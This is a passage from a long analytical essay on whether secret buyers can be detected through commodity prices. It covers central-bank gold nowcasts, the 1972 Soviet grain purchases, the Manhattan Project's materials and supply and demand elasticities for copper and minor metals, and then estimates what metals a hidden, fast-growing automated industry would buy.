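Some central banks buy more gold for their reserves than they announce. The investment bank Goldman Sachs publishes a nowcast of their purchases, meaning it uses indirect data to estimate a current amount that nobody has officially reported. Much of the data comes from Britain because London is the main wholesale market for gold. A central bank that buys bars there and wants to keep them at home has to ship them through British customs, and British trade figures show how much gold goes to each country.

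If London sends China much more gold than the Chinese central bank says it has bought, the bank may have bought the difference without reporting it, but the gold could also have gone to jewellers or private investors. According to Kitco News' *Gold price will hit $4,900/oz in 2026 on strong sovereign demand* (2026), Goldman's model tracks gold that moves through the London market into domestic vaults or to outside firms that store it for its owners.

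Goldman estimated that China bought 15 tonnes of gold in September 2025, while the official figure was 1.24 tonnes (Li, *China added 15 tons to gold reserve in September*). It estimated that all central banks together bought 64 tonnes. Mining and recycling supplied about 450 tonnes a month worldwide at the time, based on quarterly totals in *Bar and coin buying drove Q1 demand* (Street and Gopaul, 2026). China's estimated purchases were about 3% of that supply, and those of all central banks were about 14%.

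Gold was close to a record price at the time, but investment funds, private buyers and dozens of other central banks were also buying, so only the trade figures pointed to China.

### When the customs figures became incomplete

From August 2025, British trade data missed some of the gold leaving London's vaults. Reuters' *Goldman says central bank gold-buying stronger than thought, to reaccelerate* (2026) reports that Goldman corrected for this only in May 2026, when it raised its estimate of average monthly central-bank purchases over the year to March from 29 to about 50 tonnes. The old method had missed about 40% of the revised total. The estimate of 15 tonnes for China dates from this period, so it may be too low.

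An incomplete customs record is hard to notice because missing exports look the same as weak demand. A second estimate, made in a different way, can help. The World Gold Council, an industry body, publishes an estimate of total central-bank gold demand from the consultancy Metals Focus. The Council's *Central bank interest in gold remained strong in Q1* (2026) defines unreported buying as this total minus reported purchases.

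In July 2026 Metals Focus cut its estimate of central-bank buying in the first quarter from 244 to 57 tonnes. It still counted the other 187 tonnes, about 15% of the quarter's gold supply, as bought, but moved them into a category for private and unexplained demand. Standard Chartered's head of commodities research said the lower figure was closer to what people in the market had expected (Christensen, 2026, *Standard Chartered highlights healthy official sector demand*).

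The two revisions moved the estimates in opposite directions and brought them closer together. For the year to March 2026, the Metals Focus figures originally came to about 71 tonnes a month, and Goldman's to 29. After both revisions, they were 56 and 50. The closer agreement is encouraging, but the two groups may rely on some of the same information, and central banks have not published a true total to check the estimates against.

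The World Gold Council's and Goldman's estimates also agreed fairly well in the spring. The Council's *Central bank buying rose in Q2* (2026) gives 289 tonnes for the second quarter, or 96 a month, and in July Goldman put the trend at 91 a month. They diverged again in the third quarter, when central banks bought 321 tonnes, according to Council figures reported in Yicai Global's *Central Banks' Gold Purchases, Gold ETF Inflows Support Global Gold Demand* (2026). Goldman estimated 44 tonnes for July and 79 for August, so its September estimate would have to be 198 to match the Council's total.

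Goldman thought its July figure was too low. The gold that the Bank of England stores for foreign central banks had increased by 63 tonnes that month, far more than the fall in stocks at the Federal Reserve in New York. But central banks also move gold they already own between vaults. Pringle (2026), in *Central banks around the world are quietly stockpiling four times more gold*, reports that the Dutch central bank moved 86 tonnes from New York and Ottawa to London in the six months before September. Bars from Ottawa would have added to London's stocks without reducing New York's, so they could have looked like new purchases.

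China's unreported gold buying seems to have continued. Goldman's estimates for May to August 2026 total 148 tonnes, while official additions were 65 tonnes, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman’s China Gold-Buying Estimate Exceeded Reserve Additions by 83 Metric Tons* (2026). In August the gap was only about five tonnes. Goldman's monthly estimates tend to come out seven or eight weeks after the month ends, which is faster than most of the investigations in earlier sections.

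### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

In the summer of 1972, after a poor harvest, the Soviet Union's grain-trading agency sent a small team of buyers to the United States. They negotiated separately with each of the big grain companies, which kept their sales secret from one another. On 5 July one company, Continental Grain, agreed to sell 4 million tonnes of wheat and 4.5 million tonnes of feed grains. By early August the Soviet buyers had contracts for about 12 million tonnes of American wheat, more than a quarter of that year's crop. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, later valued the wheat at about $700 million.

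A purchase this large would normally raise the price before the buyer had finished, but wheat rose only slightly in July. The companies had promised to deliver wheat they mostly did not yet own. If word got out, they would have to pay more for it, so they had good reason to keep quiet and buy gradually. The government also had large stocks left over from earlier harvests, and traders were used to a surplus.

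American export subsidies also kept the demand from showing in the price foreign buyers paid. The government paid exporters the difference between the domestic price and a target of about $1.63 a bushel, so the subsidy rose with the domestic price and the Soviet Union could keep buying at nearly the same price. Officials did not abandon the target until late August, after the main contracts were complete.

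Exporters did not have to report their sales promptly, so the government had no running total of them. It knew that the Soviet Union wanted grain, and had announced a credit agreement for such purchases on 8 July, but officials expected the Soviets to buy mainly animal feed. Morton Sosland, who edited a milling trade paper in Kansas City, published fairly accurate accounts of the wheat sales that summer. Much of his information came from an anonymous caller.

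The price of wheat rose from about $1.68 a bushel in July 1972 to $3 the following May. By then the Soviet purchases were public, and poor harvests elsewhere and a weaker dollar were also pushing up the price. In 1973 Congress made exporters report their sales every week. Under the present rules they must also report very large sales by the next working day, so a foreign buyer could no longer buy a quarter of the crop without other traders finding out.

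### Silver, uranium and power for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, needed even larger shares of some materials. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, the method Iraq later copied. This required magnets with huge coils. Such coils were usually made of copper, but the armed forces needed copper for ammunition and other equipment, so in 1942 the project's managers asked the US Treasury for silver, which conducts electricity slightly better.

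The Treasury eventually lent the project about 13,300 tonnes of silver from its vaults, well over a year's output from all the world's silver mines, and the project later returned almost all of it. Buying that much in an open market would have been impossible to hide, but the loan involved no purchase for silver traders to notice.

Uranium had hardly any market before the war. Mining companies wanted the ore mainly for its radium, and manufacturers used small amounts of uranium to colour glass and pottery. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, the head of Union Minière (whose shares Dube and colleagues later studied in the Congo case), shipped about 1,200 tons of rich ore from the Belgian Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. An army officer bought the ore directly from him in September 1942. The Manhattan Project later took nearly all the uranium available to the Allies, but there was no public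 exchange on which its buying could have raised a price.

Electricity use was physically harder to hide. Oak Ridge was using roughly 300 megawatts by the late summer of 1945. Over a full year that would be 2.6 terawatt-hours, or about 1% of the 270 terawatt-hours that the United States generated. Popular accounts often put the share at one seventh, which is too high. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government company, supplied much of the power at fixed rates, and the project built its own power station. Aluminium plants in the region also used a great deal of electricity, so another big wartime customer did not look unusual.

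The government also controlled prices and rationed materials throughout the economy. When it took more of something, other users got less or waited longer, but the official price did not have to change. Shortages and secret factories were common, so a supplier who received an odd order could assume it was for some other part of the war effort.

The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project mainly from spies. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. There is no well-known case of an outsider discovering the project from its purchases of silver, uranium or electricity.

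### The cases compared

The shares below are measured against different totals, such as a year's crop or a month's supply, so they are only a rough guide. How far a given share moves a price also depends on how quickly suppliers and other buyers respond, as calculated in the next section.

| Buyer | Share of the market | What outsiders saw | Who saw it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hydrogen bomb programme, lithium | Unknown in 1953; over half of production by 1961 | Rising shares of one small producer | Alchian | January 1954, two months before the test but two and a half years after the decision to produce lithium |
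| Traders who knew of planned coups, 1952–1973 | Unknown | Small, unusual rises in share prices | Dube and colleagues | About 40 to 60 years later, using declassified dates |
| China's central bank, gold, September 2025 | About 3% of the month's supply | Gold shipments from London | Goldman Sachs | About two months |
| Soviet Union, American wheat, 1972 | More than a quarter of the year's crop | Leaks, followed by a rising price | A trade journalist, then the whole market | Weeks, with most of the price rise after the main contracts |
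| Manhattan Project, silver | Over a year of world mine output, on loan | Nothing in the market | Nobody outside, as far as is known | Not before the bomb became public |
| Manhattan Project, uranium | Nearly all the Allies' supply | No public price to watch | Soviet spies knew of the project from other evidence | Early in the project, but not through the market |
| Manhattan Project, electricity | About 1% of American generation in 1945 | A large customer among other wartime plants | Local people and power company staff, without knowing its purpose | During construction |

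## How large must hidden demand be before prices show it?

A secret buyer who takes 3% of a market may barely move the price if mines can quickly produce more and other buyers can easily use less. If neither group responds much, the same purchases can raise the price sharply. Economists have estimated both responses for many metals, so analysts can work out roughly how much a hidden buyer would have to take before the price rose noticeably.

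### A rule for the price rise

Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in price. Demand elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy after the same rise. It is normally negative, because people buy less when the price rises, but the calculation uses only its size.

Suppose a market is in balance and a hidden buyer starts taking an amount equal to *h* per cent of it. The price rises by *p* per cent, with these effects:

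1. Producers increase their output by *p* times the supply elasticity.
2. Other buyers cut their purchases by *p* times the size of the demand elasticity.
3. The price stops rising when these two amounts add up to *h*.

Therefore *p* = *h* / (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity).

If the two elasticities are 0.4 and 0.2, each 1% rise in price makes 0.6% of the market available to the hidden buyer. Purchases of 3% of the market would then raise the price by 5%.

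The rule assumes that producers did not expect the new demand, that the hidden buyer keeps buying whatever the price, and that a single price is free to move. It also leaves out stocks. Sales from warehouses or government reserves can delay the price rise, as sales of American wheat stocks did in 1972. The rule treats every response as proportional, so it is most accurate for small changes.

### How strongly do producers respond?

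Economists cannot estimate the supply elasticity from prices and output alone. Output may rise because a higher price encouraged miners to produce more, or because a new mine opened, which would lower the price. Only changes in demand reveal how producers respond to prices, so economists have to separate them from changes in supply.

Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022), in *Energy Transition Metals*, did this with annual data going back to 1879 for copper, 1900 for nickel, 1925 for cobalt and 1955 for lithium. Their model predicts each year's world economic activity, metal output and metal price from the previous four years. It then attributes the prediction errors to three kinds of surprise:

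- An unexpected boom in the world economy raises activity, output and price together.
- A strike or another loss of supply lowers output and activity but raises the price.
- Unexpected demand for one metal raises its output and price but slightly lowers world activity, because industry's costs go up.

The model also uses some events whose causes are known. For example, it treats demand from weapons makers during the Vietnam War as the largest cause of copper's price rise in 1966, and a strike in 1967 as a loss of supply. A metal's supply elasticity is the rise in its output divided by the rise in its price after an unexpected increase in demand.

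| Metal | Supply elasticity in the same year | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 |

In the first year after demand rises, companies can only recycle more metal and increase output from existing mines. A new copper, nickel or cobalt mine takes about 16 years on average from exploration to construction. Lithium producers can respond sooner because they often extract lithium from salty water pumped from underground, and a new site for this takes up to seven years.

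These elasticities come from a December 2022 draft. The published version, *Energy Transition Metals* (Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer, 2024), has the same main findings about future metal prices, but individual elasticities may have changed. A 2021 version gave lithium's same-year elasticity as 1.69.

The method affects the elasticity estimate more than the draft does. In Boer and colleagues' checks, copper's same-year elasticity ranges from 0.13 to 0.48, depending mainly on the years covered and the measure of world activity. Holding world activity constant, which is closer to what the rule requires, gives an elasticity of 0.26.

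In *Critical Minerals*, Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025) used records from 318 mines instead of world totals. They found an average elasticity of about 0.5 one year after a rise in demand. Copper was among the more responsive of the eight minerals. They suspect that studies of world totals underestimate the response because the totals hide differences between mines. But their data under-represent China, so the result may not hold for the whole market.

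Estimates of copper's demand elasticity are even less certain. *The Power of Prices* (Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier short-run estimates between 0.03 and 0.42 in absolute value, so 0.2 is a reasonable middle value. The paper's own same-year estimates for copper are close to zero for both supply and demand. Elasticities that low imply that a tiny purchase could raise the price sharply, though in practice stocks would absorb much of the purchase.

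### Copper: the threshold in tonnes

The world uses about 28 million tonnes of refined copper a year. With a supply elasticity of 0.40 and a demand elasticity of 0.2, a hidden buyer who took 1% of this, or 280,000 tonnes, would raise the price by about 1.7%. A 20% rise would take 12% of the market, or 3.4 million tonnes. (If the elasticities stay constant as the price rises, the exact figure is 11%, so the simple rule is still a good guide.)

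The table repeats the calculation with other estimates. *Understanding market sensitivity* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an American government study of 74 minerals, is the source for the first row. The study found that, for every mineral, a 1% price change moved both supply and demand by less than 1% within a year.

| Elasticities used | Supply | Demand | Price rise from hidden demand of 1% | Hidden demand for a 20% rise |
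|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaeddini and colleagues, within a year | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5.6% | 1.0 million tonnes |
| Boer and colleagues, world activity held constant | 0.26 | 0.20 (assumed) | 2.2% | 2.6 million tonnes |
| Boer and colleagues, main estimate | 0.40 | 0.20 (assumed) | 1.7% | 3.4 million tonnes |
| Bogmans and colleagues, after one year | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.9% | 5.9 million tonnes |
| Bogmans and colleagues, after five years | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 10.9 million tonnes |

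Even the lowest threshold is 3.6% of the world's copper. The later rows are higher because producers and other buyers have had more time to adjust, so a buyer that appears suddenly is easier to notice than one that grows slowly. Copper output has grown by about 2.5% a year since 1990, which is 700,000 tonnes a year at today's level. A hidden buyer whose purchases rose by 140,000 tonnes each year would take only a fifth of that growth. After ten years it would be buying 1.4 million tonnes a year, or 5% of today's market, but with the five-year elasticities the price would be less than 3% higher.

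Ordinary price movements are much larger than this. According to Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026), the New York price rose 32%, from $5.161 a pound in December 2025 to a record $6.8035 in September 2026. It then fell 15.4% in November, the largest monthly fall since 2011. The year was unusual, but a 1.7% rise would be difficult to pick out even in a much calmer year.

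The more of a price's normal movement an analyst can explain, the smaller a rise can be and still look unusual. Suppose that copper's yearly price changes have a standard deviation of 20%, and that an analyst investigates only rises of more than two standard deviations. The price would have to rise by 40%, which would take hidden demand of 24% of the market. If known causes explained three quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of 10%, and hidden demand of 12% of the market would be enough. To notice a buyer taking 1% of the market, the analyst would have to explain more than 99.8% of the variance, which no model of copper prices can do.

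### Smaller markets

A buyer needs far fewer tonnes to move the price of a minor metal. The next table uses Boer and colleagues' supply elasticities for the first four metals. The demand elasticities for nickel, cobalt and lithium come from *Estimating price elasticity of demand for mineral commodities used in lithium-ion batteries* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and Nassar, 2024). Both elasticities for gallium and dysprosium come from the 2025 study of 74 minerals. Gallium is used in specialised chips, and dysprosium is a heavy rare earth that helps magnets work at high temperatures. The market sizes are round figures for annual output.

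| Metal | Market, tonnes a year | Supply | Demand | Price rise from hidden demand of 1% | Hidden demand for a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 28 million | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.7% | 3.4 million tonnes |
| Nickel | 3.5 million | 0.70 | 0.09 | 1.3% | 550,000 tonnes |
| Cobalt | 300,000 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 47,000 tonnes |
| Lithium (metal content) | 250,000 | 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.7% | 68,000 tonnes |
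| Gallium | 750 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.1% | 135 tonnes |
| Dysprosium | 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 4.2% | About 100 tonnes |

Cobalt's price is no more sensitive than copper's to a given percentage rise in demand, but the cobalt market is so much smaller that about one seventieth of the tonnage has the same effect. For gallium, a few lorry-loads would be enough. The lithium figure is the least reliable, because the study of 74 minerals gives a supply elasticity of only 0.33, and with that value 22,000 tonnes of hidden demand would raise the price by 20%.

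Prices in small markets are also harder to interpret. Companies often buy minor metals under private contracts, and specialist publishers estimate the price by asking traders about a handful of deals. A single urgent order can therefore look like a change in the whole market, and a large long-term contract may not show up in the published price.

Many minor metals are by-products. For example, refiners extract gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, and are unlikely to process much more bauxite just because gallium has become expensive. Vertier and colleagues found that a mine's output of secondary minerals depends more on the price of its main mineral than on the secondary minerals' own prices. Government decisions can outweigh these effects. China produces almost all primary gallium, and after it restricted exports in 2023, prices elsewhere rose far above the Chinese price.

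Demand from Khan's network was far below any of these thresholds. Its Malaysian workshop bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, roughly 0.001% of the world's annual output of about 26 million tonnes at the time. With Shojaeddini and colleagues' elasticities for aluminium (0.14 for supply and 0.17 for demand), the purchase would have raised the price by 0.004%, or about five cents a tonne. Raising the price by 20% would have taken more than 5,000 such orders in one year.

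### A rise does not name its cause

Even a large price rise may have nothing to do with a secret buyer. In July 2026 the research firm BMI raised its forecast for that year's average copper price to $12,700 a tonne because of supply problems, tariffs and optimism about AI (Els, 2026, *BMI hikes copper price forecast 6.7% on supply deficits*). A day later, Els (2026, *Acid test*) reported an International Energy Agency warning that the supply outlook had worsened considerably. The conflict in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban had disrupted supplies of sulphuric acid, which some producers use to dissolve copper from ore.

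The London copper price reached a record $14,779 in September, when traders were still guessing what tariffs the United States would impose, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). By late November it had fallen by almost $3,000, to $11,826. MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) lists reasons including new tariff threats, falling technology shares, doubts about how much copper AI would need, weak Chinese demand and the prospect of higher American interest rates. A hidden buyer of 1% of the market would have added about $200 to the price, which nobody could have separated from these other effects.

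Supply and demand figures are also too imprecise to reveal such a buyer. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, estimated a world shortage of 51,000 tonnes of refined copper in July 2026 (Eastmoney, *国际铜业研究小组最新报告：2026年7月全球精炼铜市场供应缺口预计为5.1万吨*, 2026) and a surplus of 132,000 tonnes in August (Eastmoney, *国际铜研究组织：2026年8月全球精炼铜市场供应过剩13.2万吨*, 2026). That change of 183,000 tonnes is about eight times what a hidden buyer of 1% of the world's refined copper would take in a month.

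In October the group forecast that the copper surplus would more than triple by 2027 (Canadian Mining Journal, *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027*, 2026), despite demand from AI and data centres (Jamasmie, *Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds*, 2026). If the surplus failed to appear, a hidden buyer would be one possible explanation, but so would a strike or a bad forecast. Statisticians also commonly estimate a country's copper use with a materials balance, as in the earlier aluminium example, so they would count copper sent to a secret factory as ordinary use.

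Speculators can raise a commodity's price just as a new industrial customer can. In 1996 the Japanese trading company Sumitomo disclosed huge losses by a trader who had secretly propped up the copper price with large purchases. The price then plunged, even though the world's copper stocks were falling. The earlier high price had therefore been partly due to his purchases rather than to industrial demand.

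Banque de France (2025) divides past price changes for several minerals among broad causes, using data from 1912 to 2019 and a method similar to Boer and colleagues'. An investigator could use such a model to remove the effects of global booms and mine closures. But the remaining category, demand for one particular metal, would still combine any secret buyer's purchases with demand from new technologies, stockpiling and speculation.

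Mignon (2026) concludes that demand explains most movements in mineral prices, so finding that demand caused a rise would not be remarkable in itself. Stuermer estimates that an unexpected 3% expansion of the world economy raises copper's price by 10%. By the rule above, a hidden buyer would need 6% of the market, or 1.7 million tonnes, to raise the price as much.

### What stocks, regional prices and other metals add

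Other figures can rule out some explanations. The table combines the assumptions that Boer and colleagues make in different versions of their copper model.

| Cause | Copper output | Copper price | Copper stocks | Cotton price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows unexpectedly | Up | Up | No assumption | Up |
| Strike or mine accident | Down | Up | No assumption | No immediate change |
| Industry needs more copper now | Up | Up | Down | No immediate change |
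| Buyers expect to need more copper later | Up | Up | Up | No immediate change |

Warehouse stocks help distinguish copper use from copper storage. They fall when factories suddenly need more copper and rise when traders store it in expectation of a shortage or a tariff. A secret factory would reduce stocks just as an ordinary one would. But official figures cover only known stocks, so a government that moved copper into a hidden reserve would also appear to be using it.

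Regional prices can suggest where the demand is. If copper costs $12,000 a tonne in one country and shipping it to another costs $200, the price in the second country should not stay more than $200 higher for long, unless a tariff or an export ban restricts trade. A large new buyer can open a wider gap until more cargoes arrive. In November 2026 Chinese buyers were paying unusually high premiums while the world price was falling. MiningMX attributes this to a shortage of scrap and to the large amounts of copper that traders had sent to the United States earlier in the year, ahead of possible tariffs. Someone looking for a hidden factory in China would have to estimate both effects before treating the premiums as evidence of one.

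If the prices of several metals move together, the cause is probably broader than one mine or one metal's uses. On the day copper fell 5.3% in London, to $11,826, aluminium fell 3.1% and tin fell 7.3%. Worries about tariffs and the world economy could explain falls in all three metals, unlike problems at copper mines.

However, an industry that secretly bought copper, nickel and aluminium at the same time would raise all their prices, which could be mistaken for a general boom. Cotton prices can help distinguish the two. Boer and colleagues chose cotton because industry uses a lot of it but it cannot substitute for the metals they studied, so its price should rise in a general boom but not when demand rises only for metals. They got similar results with barley and coffee. If metals became more expensive while these crops did not, a boom would be a less likely explanation. A public programme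 to build power lines would produce the same pattern, though, so the investigator would still need customs or company records to find out who was buying.

### Why prices reveal only part of what traders know

Someone may discover the hidden buyer and trade on the information, which would move the price towards its new level before the purchases did. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why such trading normally doesn't move the price all the way.

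A trader who learns that a secret buyer is about to take 1% of the world's copper can expect the price to rise by about 1.7%. If the investigation cost $5 million, the trader has to buy about $300 million worth of copper to recover the cost. If the price had already risen by the full 1.7%, nobody would have a reason to pay for an investigation, but without investigations the price could not reflect the hidden demand. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that when information is costly, prices can reflect only part of it, and the people who look for it profit from the part that prices leave out.

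The model also needs some random movement in the price, so that other traders cannot tell whether a rise comes from informed buying or from a temporary shortage. Otherwise they could work out what the informed traders knew just by watching the price, and would get the information for free. The price reveals less when information costs more, because fewer traders pay for it, and when traders are more cautious, because they make smaller bets. Caution would be sensible here, since a trader who held $300 million worth of copper through November 2026 would have lost about $46 million, even if the secret buyer was real.

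People inside the programme and its suppliers already have the information, so they do not need to pay for it. Some might trade on it, as insiders apparently did before the coups. But suppliers may prefer to keep quiet, as the American grain companies did in 1972.

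## What would a machine industry's demand for metals, chips and energy look like?

A machine industry that began small would have to double many times before its copper purchases affected the price, and it would buy many other things before then. Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year comes from a model of the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). The model also gives the mix of goods that the fastest-growing economy would produce, which is a starting point for estimating what a hidden industry would buy.

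### An economy that reinvests everything

Government statisticians compile input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Binder combines the American tables, covering 398 industries, with official figures on equipment and buildings. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, these sources show what the industry uses up, what equipment and buildings it needs, and how much of them wears out. Binder then assumes that machines replace all the workers and that every industry reinvests everything it makes.

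Suppose, for simplicity, that an economy makes only machines and needs $1.20 worth of them to produce $1 worth a year. If it uses up 40 cents of each dollar of output in production and spends 10 cents replacing worn-out machines, 50 cents remain for expansion. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.50/1.20, or about 42% a year, and doubles in about 1.7 years.

Each of the 398 industries needs the products of many others. Let *x* be the list of outputs. For each dollar of output, table *A* lists the goods used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment needed. The outputs must satisfy *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*, where *g* is the growth rate. Only one mix of industries allows all of them to grow together at the fastest sustainable rate.

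Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the physical work of about four people, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre does the mental work of about 130. The table adds the cost of these machines and other costs one at a time.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, factories run as now | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
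| Mines, oil and gas need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Buildings arrive six months late, equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Less detailed data for 16 industrial countries give an average of 1.3 years with free labour, ranging from 1.0 in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany. The result is therefore not specific to the United States.

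Binder's analysis assumes full automation, with machines that can do every job, and calculates only how fast those machines could multiply. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly comments that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* starts from today's economy, which makes too few machines and metals to grow this fast. Output of both doubles within months. Output from utilities, mainly electricity, takes between 2.4 and 4.3 years to double, because power stations need so much equipment and the economy already uses most of the electricity they produce.

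A simpler calculation in the same article is more relevant to a hidden industry. It assumes that investors put a fixed share of national output into an automated industry every year and that the industry reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, the industry matches the rest of the economy after about five years, and if they put in 0.1%, it takes about twelve years. Halving the yearly contribution delays this point by only about one doubling time.

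In the United States, 0.1% of economic output is about $30 billion a year, close to the cost of the Stargate site at Abilene. A government could fit that into a military budget, and a large technology company could also afford it.

### What the industry would consist of

The fastest-growing economy would make far more machinery and metal than today's, and far fewer services and consumer goods.

| Sector | Share of American output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy | Change |
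|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 times |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change along with the economy. But robots and data centres make up so little of the total that a search for them alone would miss most of the industry. The rest would be building sites, foundries, machine shops and similar places, many of which would look ordinary from outside.

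Across a whole country, the unusual sign would be that demand for machinery and metals rose rapidly while households bought little more than before. A country preparing for war or industrialising quickly would look similar.

The industry also buys a different mix of goods than it produces. Suppose it needs $195 million of construction, $171 million of machinery, $67 million of primary metals and $64 million of electronics, in line with the table. Electronics is 13% of this total. If the industry has 95% closure for the first three items but has to buy all its electronics, its purchases fall to about $86 million, and electronics makes up 75% of them. These closure figures are invented, but any industry that learns to make its own machines before its own chips would shift its spending toward electronics.

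Purchases of machine tools might be the best evidence in the first few years, when the industry is still buying the equipment it will later copy. After that, purchases of chips and other parts it cannot make would be better evidence.

Growth on the scale of the whole world economy could not stay hidden. According to Binder, nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take about that much again. Doing so within one year would take about 35 times the 23 million tonnes or so that mines produce annually, or a great deal of some substitute. The industry has much chance of staying hidden only during its early doublings, while it is small compared with its suppliers.

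### Faster doublings later

Binder holds technology constant. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure for the first doublings but expect later ones to be much faster.

One estimate starts from the fact that American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. It shortens this to about a year or less because automated factories could run at night and AI could manage them better. In other industries, costs have halved after production doubled a certain number of times. Based on that experience, the estimate is that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

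The upper limit on growth speed is based on animals. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. This is much weaker evidence than the industrial data, because a fly builds itself from food that is already close to the right chemical composition, while a factory has to start with ore. The estimate comes from what its authors call a rough research note, and they are less confident in its conclusions than usual.

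### Did AI raise the price of copper?

The current AI build-out is a useful comparison because nobody is hiding it. Analysts can estimate how much copper it uses and check whether the price of copper changed in response.

J.P. Morgan estimates data centres' copper use in 2026 at about 475,000 tonnes, or 1.7% of a market of 28.7 million tonnes, as Pitts reports in the mining publication Skillings. Morgan Stanley estimates 740,000 tonnes, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). SMM gives this as 2.1% of demand, which implies a market of 35 million tonnes that probably includes scrap that factories melt down themselves. Morgan Stanley's figure would be 2.6% of J.P. Morgan's market total.

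Kpler's *Copper* (2026) estimates about 500,000 tonnes, with a range of 300,000 to 700,000. The data firm assumes 15–20 gigawatts of new data centres and 27–40 tonnes of copper per megawatt, but multiplying these figures gives 405,000 to 800,000 tonnes, a range that includes both banks' estimates. New power lines and substations for these sites would take another 300,000 to 500,000 tonnes, though other customers would share some of this infrastructure.

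New demand equal to 1.7–2.6% of the copper market would raise the price by about 3–4% with the main elasticities from the previous section, or by 10–14% with the lowest ones. Both ranges overstate the effect in a single year, because data centres were already using a lot of copper before 2026.

The actual rise was much larger. Copper averaged $9,347 a tonne in London in the first quarter of 2025 (J.P. Morgan, 2025) and briefly passed $14,500 in January 2026 (J.P. Morgan, 2026), an increase of 55%. Data centres probably caused less than a tenth of the increase, and at most about a quarter.

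The surge in copper prices had other causes. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Copper price hits record $13,000/t as rally continues* (2026) reports that traders moved copper into the United States in case of tariffs, while several large mines had problems. According to The Northern Miner's *JP Morgan sees $5.50 copper, deficit worsening*, J.P. Morgan counted about 800,000 tonnes a year of lost mine output in 2025 and 2026. Argus, which reports commodity prices, concluded that physical demand from consumers had not been a major cause of the surge.

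Stockpiling alone was similar in scale to AI's demand. Morgan Stanley calculated that the United States had imported 335,000 tonnes more than it needed by about the middle of 2026, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. At a yearly rate, the excess was 2.3% of world demand, slightly more than the bank's estimate for data centres. Known stocks worldwide had already grown by 540,000 tonnes by April.

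Kpler nevertheless argues that AI sets the copper price, because data centres use about as much copper as the yearly increase in world demand, some 450,000 tonnes. But data centres also used copper in 2025, so only the increase in their use contributed to demand growth in 2026. Kpler itself estimates that AI requires an extra 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes.

Copper's later fall makes the connection look even weaker. At the end of November 2026 the New York price was only 4.7% higher than a year earlier, according to Morningstar. The largest technology companies were on course to increase their capital spending by about 70% that year, so the price had risen and fallen while construction continued. On 4 December copper was trading at about $12,051 a tonne in London, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026).

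Data-centre builders hardly care what copper costs, as Kpler says, because it is only about 1% of the cost of a complete AI data centre. At 27 tonnes per megawatt and $13,500 a tonne, the copper costs about $365,000 per megawatt, so Kpler's figure of $50,000 is too low. Binder's figures put the whole data centre at roughly $35 million per megawatt. If the price of copper doubled, the builders would still buy it, and other users would have to cut back.

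Robots may eventually need more copper than data centres do now. A widely quoted figure of 1.6 million tonnes a year for humanoid robots by 2040 comes from a scenario in S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) in which a billion of them are in use by then. The scenario assumes that factories make 205 million robots that year, each containing 8 kilograms of copper. Demand would be 400,000 tonnes with 250 million robots in use, and 16.5 million tonnes with 10 billion.

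The 1.6 million tonnes would be about 6% of today's market. If that demand appeared suddenly, the price might rise by nearly 10%. If it grew over many years and miners expected it, the rise would be closer to 3%.

### Why memory, turbines and power reacted more

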